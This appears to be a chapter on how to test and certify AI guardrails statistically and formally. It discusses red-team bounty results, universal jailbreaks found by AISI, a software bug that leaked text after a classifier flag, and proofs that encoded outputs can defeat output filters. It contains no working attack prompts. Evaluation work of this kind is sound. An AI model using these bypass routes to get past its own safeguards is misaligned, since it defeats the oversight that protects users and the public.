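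One set of experiments used a language model to write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The experiments then used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

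An assessor could adapt the idea to a guardrail by looking at the lowest scores among harmful conversations. Suppose 1% of them score below 0.90 and 0.1% score below 0.80. If the share keeps falling tenfold for each 0.10 drop in score, about 0.0016% score below the threshold of 0.62. Confirming that rate directly would take almost 190,000 harmful conversations.

This estimate assumes that the pattern continues. A small group of conversations in an unfamiliar code might score 0.10 without affecting the scores just below 0.90. If none of them were in the sample, the line would not reflect them. The fit also depends on a few extreme items, so one wrong label could change it considerably.

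Jones and colleagues assumed that the test questions and later questions came from the same distribution. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and their forecasts covered sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They list uncertainty estimates as future work, so the method does not yet provide a confidence bound. Until it does, an assessor can use the method to reject a guardrail whose scores suggest too many misses, or to decide where to collect more test items, but not to certify a miss rate that the test itself could not confirm.

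## Testing against deliberate attackers

Random sampling works for ordinary traffic but is a poor way to find the weak points that attackers look for. Suppose one phrasing always gets past the example guardrail and appears by chance in 1 of every 100,000 harmful conversations. A zero-failure test with 299 random harmful conversations has a 0.3% chance of including it.

Makers of fingerprint and face recognition systems have the same problem. They measure a false accept rate by checking how often the system confuses two people, neither of whom is trying to pass for the other. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules of an industry certification scheme, this rate doesn't show how a product behaves under a dedicated attack. The scheme therefore tests attacks separately and accepts much worse results. At its strictest level for device login, the false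 accept rate must be below 0.01%, but a product can pass even if almost 7% of attacks of each type succeed.

### Why no percentage covers all attacks

The percentage of adversarial inputs that a vendor says its guardrail stops depends on which inputs the vendor counts. Suppose the guardrail stops 900 of 1,000 attack prompts, or 90%. If the vendor adds 9,000 rewordings of the blocked prompts, and the guardrail stops those too, the figure rises to 99%, although the same 100 prompts still get through. A representative sample would solve this, but nobody can draw one because there is no complete list of attacks and attackers keep inventing more.

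ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), the international standard for testing whether biometric systems detect attacks, describes the same difficulty with fake fingerprints. Small differences in material, thickness or moisture can change the result, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of types of fake. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the resulting error rates still would not apply to new materials.

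A developer can make narrower claims about attackers by reporting the results for each attack class, the effort attackers needed to find a failure, and how often new classes still appear.

### Results for each attack class

The standard gives an example to show why testers should report results for each type of fake separately. Two systems each face 100 attempts with each of ten types of fake. The first detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, which is 90% overall. The second detects 85% of every type. The second is safer, because anyone who learns about the tenth type can defeat the first system every time. The first would be better only if something else prevented attackers from using that type.

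Most of the standard's terms have a close equivalent for guardrails. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022), written by a testing laboratory, distinguishes tests of the attack detector alone from tests of the full system, and each kind has its own error rate:

| Biometric term | Meaning | Equivalent for a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| **Presentation attack instrument (PAI)** | An object used in an attack, such as a mask | One attack prompt |
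| **PAI species** | Instruments that people make by the same method | An attack class |
| **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER)** | Share of attacks of one species that the detector takes for genuine | The guardrail's miss rate for one attack class |
| **Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR)** | Share of attacks of one species that the full system accepts | Share of attacks in one class that get a harmful answer from the guardrail and main model together |

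ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a measurement standard that sets no pass mark or conformance levels, according to VU Security's vendor guide, *ISO/IEC 30107-3*. A company that advertises "ISO 30107-3 testing" has therefore stated the method used to test its product, but not the result.

The FIDO scheme adds pass marks and sample sizes. An accredited laboratory chooses 14 species, four of which it tailors to the product's technology. For each species, it makes one instrument for each of 15 people and tries each instrument ten times, giving 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total. To meet the 7% limit, a product can accept at most 10 of the 150 attempts for each species. An easier level allows 15%, or 22 attempts. Products that check identity remotely by face must also accept no more than 84 of the 2,100 attempts, or 4%.

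The limit for each species catches failures that the overall limit would allow. If a product accepted 40 attempts with one species and none with the others, its overall rate would be 1.9%, but it would fail because its rate for that species would be 27%.

These samples are too small to support a strict claim. Even if the attempts were independent, 10 successes in 150 would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 11%, well above the 7% limit. Ten attempts with the same mask are not independent, and with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 150 attempts would provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones. To show that the example guardrail misses at most 1% of the attacks in each of 20 known classes, a tester would need at least 299 independent attacks per class with no misses, or 5,980 in total.

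FIDO's rules require laboratories to check that each instrument is a valid attack, for example by trying it on a similar system with no attack detection. A guardrail tester should likewise run each attack with the guardrail switched off, because an attack can get past a guardrail and still produce a useless answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by putting graduate-level science questions to Claude Opus 4 through two attacks. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They found the difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that do less damage to the answers.

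FIDO requires laboratories to give the vendor their attack recipes well before the test. This rule would be a mistake for guardrails because a developer could train on the test attacks, so a certifier should hold some of them back. FIDO's tests also cover only attacks that require minimal expertise, so a certificate based on them provides little evidence of resistance to skilled attackers.

### Hours without a success

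Effort-based claims are meant for skilled attackers. The rule of three applies to hours of red-teaming as well as test items. If a red team finds successful attacks at a constant average rate and has found none in T hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 3/T. With no successes in 3,000 hours, the bound is about 1 success per 1,000 hours for attackers like those on the red team.

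The example guardrail's safety case includes the sub-claim that attackers need at least 40 hours of skilled work. No test can support that wording, because someone may get lucky in the first hour. But at a rate of 1 success per 1,000 hours, an attacker has about a 4% chance of succeeding within 40 hours. The developer could therefore claim instead that at most 4% of attackers with a stated level of skill and access would succeed in that time. If 500 such people each tried for 40 hours, up to 20 might succeed, and one of them could publish the method.

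The constant rate is the weakest assumption, because attackers learn as they go. Suppose every working attack takes at least 30 hours to develop. A red team of 300 people who spend ten hours each would never find one, yet the formula would still give 1 success per 1,000 hours. If 75 people spent 40 hours each, the total would still be 3,000 hours, but the 4% claim would no longer depend on a constant rate. Each person would be one trial of the claim, and 75 trials without a success give a bound of 3.9%. A report should therefore give the hours per person as well as the total.

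Time is also only one part of effort. Security evaluators rate "attack potential" by combining time with expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. ISO/IEC 19989-3 (2020), a standard for evaluating the security of biometric products, has a clause on rating a product's resistance and an annex of worked examples for attack potential. A guardrail developer could use a similar rating to distinguish 40 hours of typing by a novice from 40 hours of work by an expert with a cluster of computers.

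A claim about how much effort it takes to defeat a guardrail can become outdated even if the guardrail doesn't change. Once someone publishes a working attack, others need only the time it takes to copy it. Better tools can also reduce the time an attack takes. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a new tool made attackers ten times faster, a guardrail that used to take 40 hours to defeat would take four. The claim should therefore include the test date and the tools the red team had.

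### Estimating how many attacks come from unseen classes

A developer with a long record of successful attacks can estimate how much its red teams have yet to find. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good devised the method, now called Good–Turing estimation. If N is the number of recorded successes and N₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once, the chance that the next success belongs to an unseen class is about:

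P(new class) = N₁ / N

Suppose red teams have recorded 200 successful attacks on the example guardrail, and 12 attack classes appear only once in that record. The estimated probability that the next success belongs to a new class is 12/200, or 6%, because if any one of the 200 successes had arrived last, its class would have been new only if it was one of those 12. If the red teams succeed once every five hours, the next 100 hours should bring about 20 successes and about one new class.

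The estimate has a margin of error. If another eight classes appear exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence bound at about 10%. The formula is also useless for a guardrail that attackers rarely defeat, because its result is 100% after one recorded success and undefined after none.

The estimate depends on how the developer defines a class. It would be 100% if analysts treated every attack as its own class, and zero if they put all 200 into one. Analysts need to write the definitions before they look at the results, and a second analyst should sort the attacks independently.

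Good–Turing estimation also assumes that each new success is drawn at random from the same population as the earlier ones. Red team members who share tips break this assumption. If 100 of the 200 successes were copies of one attack that someone posted in a group chat, removing the copies would double the estimate to 12%.

The 6% estimate no longer holds once the developer fixes the guardrail. If the fix blocks every known class of attack, any later success must come from a new class, so the chance of a success being new rises from 6% to 100%. The 6% is also a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed after the fix, because attackers who find that the old methods have stopped working will put their effort into new ones. One success every five hours would become one every 83 hours only if they divided their time as before.

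### Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of this kind on a guardrail. The guardrail, developed at Anthropic, used input and output classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, including experienced red team members, to attack a prototype. Participants tried to get answers to ten harmful questions with a single universal jailbreak, for rewards of up to $15,000.

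The researchers estimated from usage logs that the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No participant got more than six answers that matched an unguarded model's level of detail.

With 3,000 hours as a cautious total, this result gives a bound of 1 success per 1,000 hours. But a success here means a universal jailbreak, and participants did extract some harmful information, so the bound would not help a certifier worried about a single dangerous answer. If all 405 people took part, they averaged about 12 hours each, so the programme may also provide little evidence about attackers who persist for weeks.

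One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to an error in the surrounding software that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer, so they did not count it as a weakness in the classifiers. That is reasonable for research on classifiers, but a user would still have received the harmful text. In the example safety case, the same error would disprove the sub-claim that nothing bypasses the guardrail.

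The prototype blocked far more harmless requests than an operator could accept. The often-quoted increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on live traffic comes from a later version, which also used 23.7% more compute. The researchers tested that version with automated attacks, and the model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers, compared with 14% without. A developer therefore could not cite the prototype's thousands of hours of human testing and the later version's low false-block rate in the same claim.

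### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested four later systems with a similar bounty programme. The first was a version of the 2025 design. The second assessed each answer together with the request that led to it. The third used a small classifier to flag suspicious conversations for a larger one to check. The fourth, the production system, used signals from inside the main model for the first check, which took almost no extra compute.

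An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The confidence bounds in the table are calculated from the reported counts and assume that attempts are independent.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | 95% bound per million | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
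| **2025 design** | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 29.7 | 0.073% |
| **Answer judged with request** | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 27.9 | 0.038% |
| **Two stages** | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 18.5 | 0.036% |
| **Production system** | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 24.0 | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest measured rate, but this is thin evidence for Cunningham and colleagues' claim that it is the most robust of the four. The rate is based on one successful attack, and its confidence bound is higher than that of the two-stage system, which had almost three times as many attempts. Even if the production system were no harder to attack than the 2025 design, there would be about a 15% chance of it accounting for at most one of their 14 combined successful attacks. The systems also protected different models, and the bounty's questions and payments changed during the programme.

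Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. This puts an upper bound of about 1 per 580 hours on the rate of finding universal jailbreaks. The new system may well be better than the 2025 prototype, but its bound is weaker because people spent less time attacking it.

Rates per attempt are harder to interpret than rates per hour. The 198,000 attempts come to about 114 an hour. A participant who used a program to send ten times as many poor attempts would lower the rate per attempt without making the guardrail any safer.

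No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak that could answer all the target questions for the two-stage system. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A claim of robustness based on the bounty alone would therefore have been wrong for those experts, even though it was correct for attackers like the participants.

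### AISI's safeguard tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses specialists, and its results are less comforting. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. These reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. According to AISI's review of its year, its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

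The effort required to break safeguards has risen for some systems. AISI compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Breaking the first model's safeguards took ten minutes of expert time because a publicly known method worked. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

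This is good evidence that the second set of safeguards was harder to defeat, but one timing gives little information about the average time needed to defeat it. If success came at a constant rate, a single success after seven hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average from about two hours to more than 270. To claim an average of seven hours, a developer would need several teams to start from scratch and record their times separately.

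The time needed to break safeguards also differs between subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, contrasted five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. The effort depended more on how much developers had invested in safeguards than on how capable the model was. A guardrail vendor who quotes the biology figure for a product that also screens for fraud could overstate its resistance by a factor of 30.

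The problem still appears in more recent results. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. Against another system, the team used an algorithm that sent thousands of prompts. When attacks are automated, hours of human work may be a poor measure of effort, so the report should also include the number of attempts and the computing costs.

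A time to failure also needs a false-block rate beside it, because a developer can make attacks slower simply by lowering the threshold.

### What a certifier should ask for

For the example guardrail, no red-team report can justify a claim that attackers will fail. It can support a claim about named attack classes and a stated amount of effort, if the certifier has at least the following:

- **Skill.** The report should describe the attackers' experience, including any earlier success against similar guardrails. At least one team should be independent specialists with automated tools, since a bounty programme alone may not attract them.
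- **Access.** The certifier needs to know whether the team could see scores, thresholds or design documents, and whether it attacked the exact version up for certification. Rate limits and account bans should be off during the test, as FIDO recommends for rate limits.
- **Budget.** This includes the hours for each person, the number of attempts, the computing costs and the pay. A $15,000 reward may not attract the effort that a criminal group or a state would invest.
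- **Stopping rule.** The developer should fix the length of the test in advance and report every test it runs. As with zero-failure tests, repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck.
- **Disclosure of failures.** The certifier should see every success, including partial answers and faults in the surrounding software, along with the rules for grading them. Anthropic used language models to grade answers in both programmes, so people should check a sample of the attempts that the grader marked as failures.
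- **A retest after fixes.** A repaired guardrail is a new version, and the hours without success against the old one do not count towards its bound.

Attack details can be disclosed to the certifier without being published for attackers to use. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of software that detects attacks on face recognition. According to *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)*, an account by the vendor Paravision, the report numbers the attack types but describes only those that several vendors detected well. For example, it describes "Type 3" as a flexible silicone mask but does not describe Types 1 and 2. A guardrail certificate could list attack classes in the same way, with full details given only to the certifier and the developer.

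The retest should have two parts. In the first, the tester replays every recorded attack to check that the fixes work. Some of these attacks should be kept out of the developer's training data. Cunningham and colleagues built their replay set of about 7,000 exchanges using only red team members whose work had never gone into training. In the second part, attackers who know what the developer changed search for new failures for as many hours as the claim requires. The tester also remeasures the false-block rate at the new threshold, because a fix that stops an attack may also block harmless conversations that resemble it.

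## What formal methods can prove

However many attacks a red team tries, the next one may succeed. A formal guarantee can cover cases that nobody has tried, because it is a mathematical proof that a property holds whenever its stated premises hold. Four kinds of mathematical result apply to guardrails, and each has a different use in a safety case:

| Kind of result | Example | Use in the safety case |
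|---|---|---|
| **Proof about the surrounding software** | No answer reaches the user without an allow verdict | Supports the sub-claim that nothing bypasses the guardrail |
| **Proof about the classifier** | Every point in a defined region scores above the threshold | Reveals weak points, but supports a miss rate only if harmful conversations fall inside the region |
| **Statistical certificate** | The calibrated guardrail misses at most 1% of harmful conversations on average | Sets the threshold and supports a claim about ordinary traffic |
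| **Impossibility result** | For some models, no fast filter can recognise all harmful prompts | Rules out a claim that guardrails can stop every attack on every model |

### No answer without an allow verdict

The example guardrail's certificate assumes that the system blocks the conversation if the guardrail fails to respond. A developer can prove this because it is a property of ordinary software and has an exact definition. The diagram shows how the system could handle each finished answer:

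```
            allow verdict for this answer
CHECKING ──────────────────────────────────▶ RELEASED
    │
    │   block verdict
    │   error or unreadable verdict
    │   no verdict within 2 seconds
    ▼
BLOCKED   (final: a late allow verdict changes nothing)
```

Only one arrow leads to RELEASED, and the system follows it only after an allow verdict for the answer it is holding. No arrow leads out of BLOCKED, so an answer that has timed out stays blocked. A person can check a design this small by hand. Real systems handle many conversations at once, with retries and restarts, so developers use a model checker, a program that explores every state the design can reach and reports any path that breaks the rule.

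A proof that no answer is released without a verdict covers every path in the design. Testing is a poor substitute because a rare combination of events might release only one answer in a million without a verdict. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 3 million test answers without a failure.

Errors need their own path to BLOCKED. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shared a January 2024 response in which the content filter had failed and returned the message "The contents are not filtered". The answer was empty, so nothing harmful got through, but a program that checked only whether the filter had flagged something could have treated that message as a pass.

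A system that blocks whenever the guardrail fails will also block harmless conversations. If the guardrail timed out on 1% of conversations, the system would block about 10,000 harmless ones a day, ten times what the 0.1% limit allows. The developer therefore has to count timeouts in the false-block rate.

The proof applies to the design, and the real system may differ from it. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme, a software error let more of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. The diagram above would not have revealed this error because it treats an answer as a single piece. If a system sends answers piece by piece, the developer needs to prove the property for each piece.

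### Showing which guardrail ran

A customer or regulator who reads such a proof still needs to know that the developer is running the code it describes. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) see this as a weakness of formally verified AI agents, because outsiders have to trust the developer who supplies the proof.

A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer, can provide some of the missing evidence. It calculates a fingerprint of a program as it loads, then signs a statement containing the fingerprint with a key the developer cannot obtain. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to show that a particular open-source guardrail ran before an answer went out. The signed statement also covers the request and the answer, so a user can check that nobody has altered them. In 210 trials, the check detected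 every deliberate change to the guardrail's code, the statement or the answer. Running the guardrail and generating answers took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and the larger server cost about 18 times as much per hour.

However, Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, missed 46% of unsafe items, and the signed statements were equally valid for the misses. They therefore warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety. When they ran Llama Guard through an outside company's service, the signed statement could show that the program had called the service, but not which version of the model had answered. The developer of the example guardrail would therefore have to run the classifier inside the protected area to support a claim about version 3.1.

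Duddu and colleagues do run the models inside the protected area, and they apply the idea to agents. Before an agent starts work, their system lists the tool calls and system calls that the user's task requires. A monitor then compares each action with the list and blocks any that don't match. This comparison follows exact rules, but the system also uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with privacy law. An assessor would have to test that model's error rates as they would a guardrail's.

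### Earlier proofs about classifiers

Proofs about the classifier itself are much harder. In image recognition, a typical proof shows that no small change to the pixel values can alter the classification. Text has no good equivalent of a small pixel change, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* reviews the earlier methods. Exact solvers such as Reluplex (2017) and Marabou (2019) turn a network into a set of constraints and search for an input that breaks the rule being checked, but the search takes far too long for a modern language model. Faster methods estimate the range of values each layer could produce, but the errors build up from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything useful.

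Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input's embedding (its numerical form) and guarantees that the verdict stays the same within a certain distance of it. It works on large models, but the developer has to retrain the classifier on noisy inputs. ANTONIO (2023) came closer to capturing the meaning of text by drawing boxes around the embeddings of altered sentences.

### Defining harm inside the model

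*Beyond Red-Teaming* adapts ANTONIO's boxes but leaves the text and most of the network out of the proof. The method has four steps:

1. Run known harmful prompts through the classifier and record each one's representation, the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer.
2. Define a region that encloses these representations.
3. Find the point in the region with the lowest score.
4. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the region. If not, the region contains a "safety hole".

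The third step is easy because the final layer is simple. It multiplies each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A higher sum always gives a higher score. If the region is a box in which each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible sum is:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢ · lᵢ, wᵢ · uᵢ) + b

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is 0. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. This is above the example guardrail's threshold of 0.62, which proves that the classifier flags everything in the box defined by these ranges. If the first number could be as low as 0.7, the lowest sum would be 0.4 and the score 0.60, so the classifier would not flag some points in the box.

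The researchers defined harmful regions in two ways. The first used either a single box around all the harmful representations or several boxes around clusters of them. The second used a Gaussian mixture, which describes the representations as one or more bell-shaped clouds. Because these clouds have no edges, the second method gives the percentage of modelled harmful representations that score above the threshold.

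They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 toxic records in the ToxiGen dataset. Every box configuration they verified had holes, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds they tried.

This result is less informative than it seems. The lowest-scoring toxic prompts scored 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama, all below the thresholds. A single box around all 10,000 representations includes those prompts, so it was bound to contain points that score below the threshold. Sorting the scores would have shown this.

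The Gaussian results are harder to interpret. The table compares them with an ordinary test on 100 toxic prompts from the same dataset, using the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives.

| Classifier | Toxic test prompts caught | Share above the threshold in the Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 86 of 100 | 55% |
| **GPT-2** | 85 of 100 | 90% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 100 of 100 | 80% |

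If the clouds described the data well, the two columns would be close. The differences for BERT and Llama are too large to be due to chance. *Beyond Red-Teaming* treats the 55% as a sign that BERT's safety margin is weak, but a badly fitting cloud could also explain it. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simplified cloud that ignores correlations between the numbers, which they acknowledge may distort its spread.

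### Does the region contain the harm?

Even a successful proof would apply only to representations inside the region. The researchers built boxes from 9,900 toxic prompts and checked how many of another 100 fell inside. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of them. Using several smaller boxes raised this to 28% at most, and let in more harmless prompts. A proof about these boxes would not cover roughly three-quarters of new toxic prompts, even from the same dataset. It would also not cover kinds of harm missing from the 9,900, such as requests for help with weapons.

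Trying to close this gap by sampling would make the proof redundant. If 299 random harmful conversations all fell inside a region where the classifier provably flags everything, the miss rate would be at most 1%, with 95% confidence. But the developer could get the same bound without the proof by running those conversations through the guardrail. The region would add something only if it came from an independent definition of harm, and nobody has such a definition in terms of a network's internal numbers.

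The method may be more useful for finding faults. All the experiments together took only about four hours of GPU computing, and other people can repeat the calculation exactly. Its main drawback for this purpose is that nobody can convert a hole back into a prompt, so the developer learns that a weakness may exist but not what text would trigger it.

### Nine misses in 999

Statistical certificates don't require a mathematical definition of harm, because people label the examples. Conformal risk control is a rule for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate within a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for any error measure that never rises as a system becomes more cautious. The miss rate qualifies because lowering the threshold for flagging content never adds misses.

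The developer collects n harmful conversations, called calibration items, and chooses the highest threshold at which the number of misses, k, satisfies:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 items and a 1% target, k + 1 can be at most 10, so the rule allows nine misses. The added 1 is the next harmful conversation, which the developer has not seen and cautiously counts as a miss.

The proof starts by adding the next harmful conversation to the 999 and finding the highest threshold at which the guardrail misses at most ten of the 1,000. If the new conversation comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the misses is at most 1%. The developer can't calculate this threshold without seeing the new conversation, but the developer's own threshold is never higher, because a threshold with at most nine misses in the 999 has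 at most ten in the 1,000. A lower threshold can't cause more misses, so the chance of missing the new conversation is still at most 1%.

The rule fails for a measure that can rise as the guardrail gets stricter, such as the combined loss from misses and false blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected error could then be almost the worst possible. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such measures by requiring the algorithm that chooses the setting to be stable.

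### An average is not a bound

The 1% limit applies to an average over both the calibration data and the next item, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many developers each calibrated a guardrail on their own 999 conversations, the true miss rates would average at most 1%, but some guardrails would miss more than that. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also distinguishes this average from the risk of an unlucky calibration sample, which the standard guarantee doesn't control.

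*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formula for how much the result varies between calibration samples. With nine misses allowed in 999, about 46% of guardrails would have a true miss rate above 1%, and 5% would have one above 1.6%. To be 95% confident that a particular guardrail's miss rate is at most 1%, the developer could allow only four misses.

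Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation when they used the method on a model that outlines growths in images of the gut. They set a 10% target for the share of each growth that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits probably exceeded 10%. Someone certifying a single guardrail therefore needs the bound, although a regulator responsible for hundreds might reasonably care about the average.

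Both kinds of certificate require future conversations to resemble the calibration items. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that break this condition, so a developer could use it to allow for gradual change in the conversations.

### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies these ideas to a language model's answers. A guardrail scores each statement as the model writes it. If a statement looks unsafe, the system generates it again.

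The researchers then calculate an upper limit on the average risk at a chosen confidence level. This is closer to a 95% bound than to conformal risk control. If all 299 calibration answers had a risk of zero, the formula would give a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the same as the zero-failure test.

Tests of the method used two sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the model's refusals. The method had the lowest risk of the six compared. When the certificate was used to choose settings with a risk of at most 10%, every setting stayed below 10% in the tests. The method took about seven seconds per answer, or less than five with stored intermediate results. Generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds.

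Kang and colleagues define risk as the probability of "unsafe" that the guardrail itself assigns. This is a weakness, because a guardrail that labelled everything safe would receive a perfect certificate. Regenerating answers until the guardrail accepts them also does not correct its mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 original answers are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly accepts two of them along with all 80 harmless ones. About 2.4% of the accepted answers would be harmful, even if the guardrail gave each a risk close to zero.

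Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier and could be invalidated by new kinds of queries or attacks. A developer could remove the dependence on the classifier by having people label the calibration answers, but with yes-or-no labels, the exact binomial bound is simpler and at least as tight.

### What filters cannot do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) tries to prove that filters must fail. It starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program will do something forbidden. A filter therefore cannot correctly judge every program that a language model might write. The paper acknowledges that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but it points out that detecting malicious software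 is hard in practice too.

Output guards also have a proven limit. If a user can get the model to write its answer in a code that only the user can read, any harmless-looking text might encode a harmful answer. A filter that sees only the text and must block every possible encoding has to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter does not know the code. It doesn't cover guards that also read the user's instructions.

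*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is some language model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, such that no input filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has spent a set amount of computing time. The model has enough time to recover the message, but the filter doesn't. The filter also lacks full access to the model's internals.

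Ball and colleagues' theorem about output guards applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the proof constructs a new model and a new definition of harm. It does not show that familiar harms, such as instructions for making a weapon, are impossible to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to judge.

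They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This goes further than the theorems, which show only that some models defeat such filters. They accept that their model for the input theorem may be contrived, but argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a weakness that had once seemed artificial.

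Neither paper gives an error rate, so neither rules out a 1% miss rate on ordinary traffic. But both give an assessor good reason to reject a claim that a guardrail stops all attacks, and to ask how much computing time the guardrail has relative to the main model. The theorem about input guards does not fully cover a guardrail that uses signals from inside the main model, as Anthropic's 2026 production system does. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating filtering as a security problem and adding measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

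### How proof depends on testing

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Suppose the developer of the example guardrail proves that no answer reaches the user without an allow verdict, and a test shows with 95% confidence that the guardrail wrongly allows at most 1% of harmful conversations. Together, these results support the claim that at most 1% of harmful conversations get through to the user. But the claim also depends on premises that only reviews and tests can support: that the running code matches the design, that the test conversations resemble real ones, and that the labels are right.

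The case for formal guarantees is strong for untried attacks and very rare failures, where testing is weakest. A proof can cover every case within its premises, and someone who distrusts the developer can recheck it. Writing a proof also forces the developer to settle details that a test plan may overlook, such as what happens to a verdict that arrives after the timeout.

Sceptics reply that "harmful" is the hardest part of the claim to prove because it has no mathematical definition. Replacing it with a box in the model's representation space or another guardrail's score makes a proof possible, but the replacement must then be shown to match real harm. Buyers may also overestimate what a proof covers. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that comes with proof that its guardrail ran, yet still misleads users because its developer has found a way past it.

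Sceptics of formal methods are right about the classifiers in current guardrails, but formal methods can prove useful properties of the surrounding software. The developer of the example guardrail should prove that the system blocks on failure, then spend most of the remaining effort on labelled test conversations and red-teaming. Someone also has to search for other routes to the main model, because users could bypass the guardrail through a forgotten debugging interface even if the proof is valid.

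## Using and maintaining a certified guardrail

Suppose the example guardrail passes a larger test and earns its certificate. It missed 0.5% of the fraud conversations, 1% of those about cyberattacks and 3% of those about weapons. It blocked 4% of harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones and 0.03% of other harmless ones. Another company can infer that version 3.1, at a threshold of 0.62, stays within the certified limits of 1% and 0.1% on traffic like the original assistant's, but the company's own traffic may be quite different.

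For example, a chemical supplier might find that weapons account for 60% of the harmful conversations in its service, cyberattacks for 30% and fraud for 10%. The guardrail's miss rate for that mix would be 2.15%. If a fifth of the supplier's harmless conversations resembled harmful ones, the false-block rate would be about 0.8%, eight times the certified limit. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers a different mix of conversations. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rates by topic and use them to calculate the overall rates for its own service.

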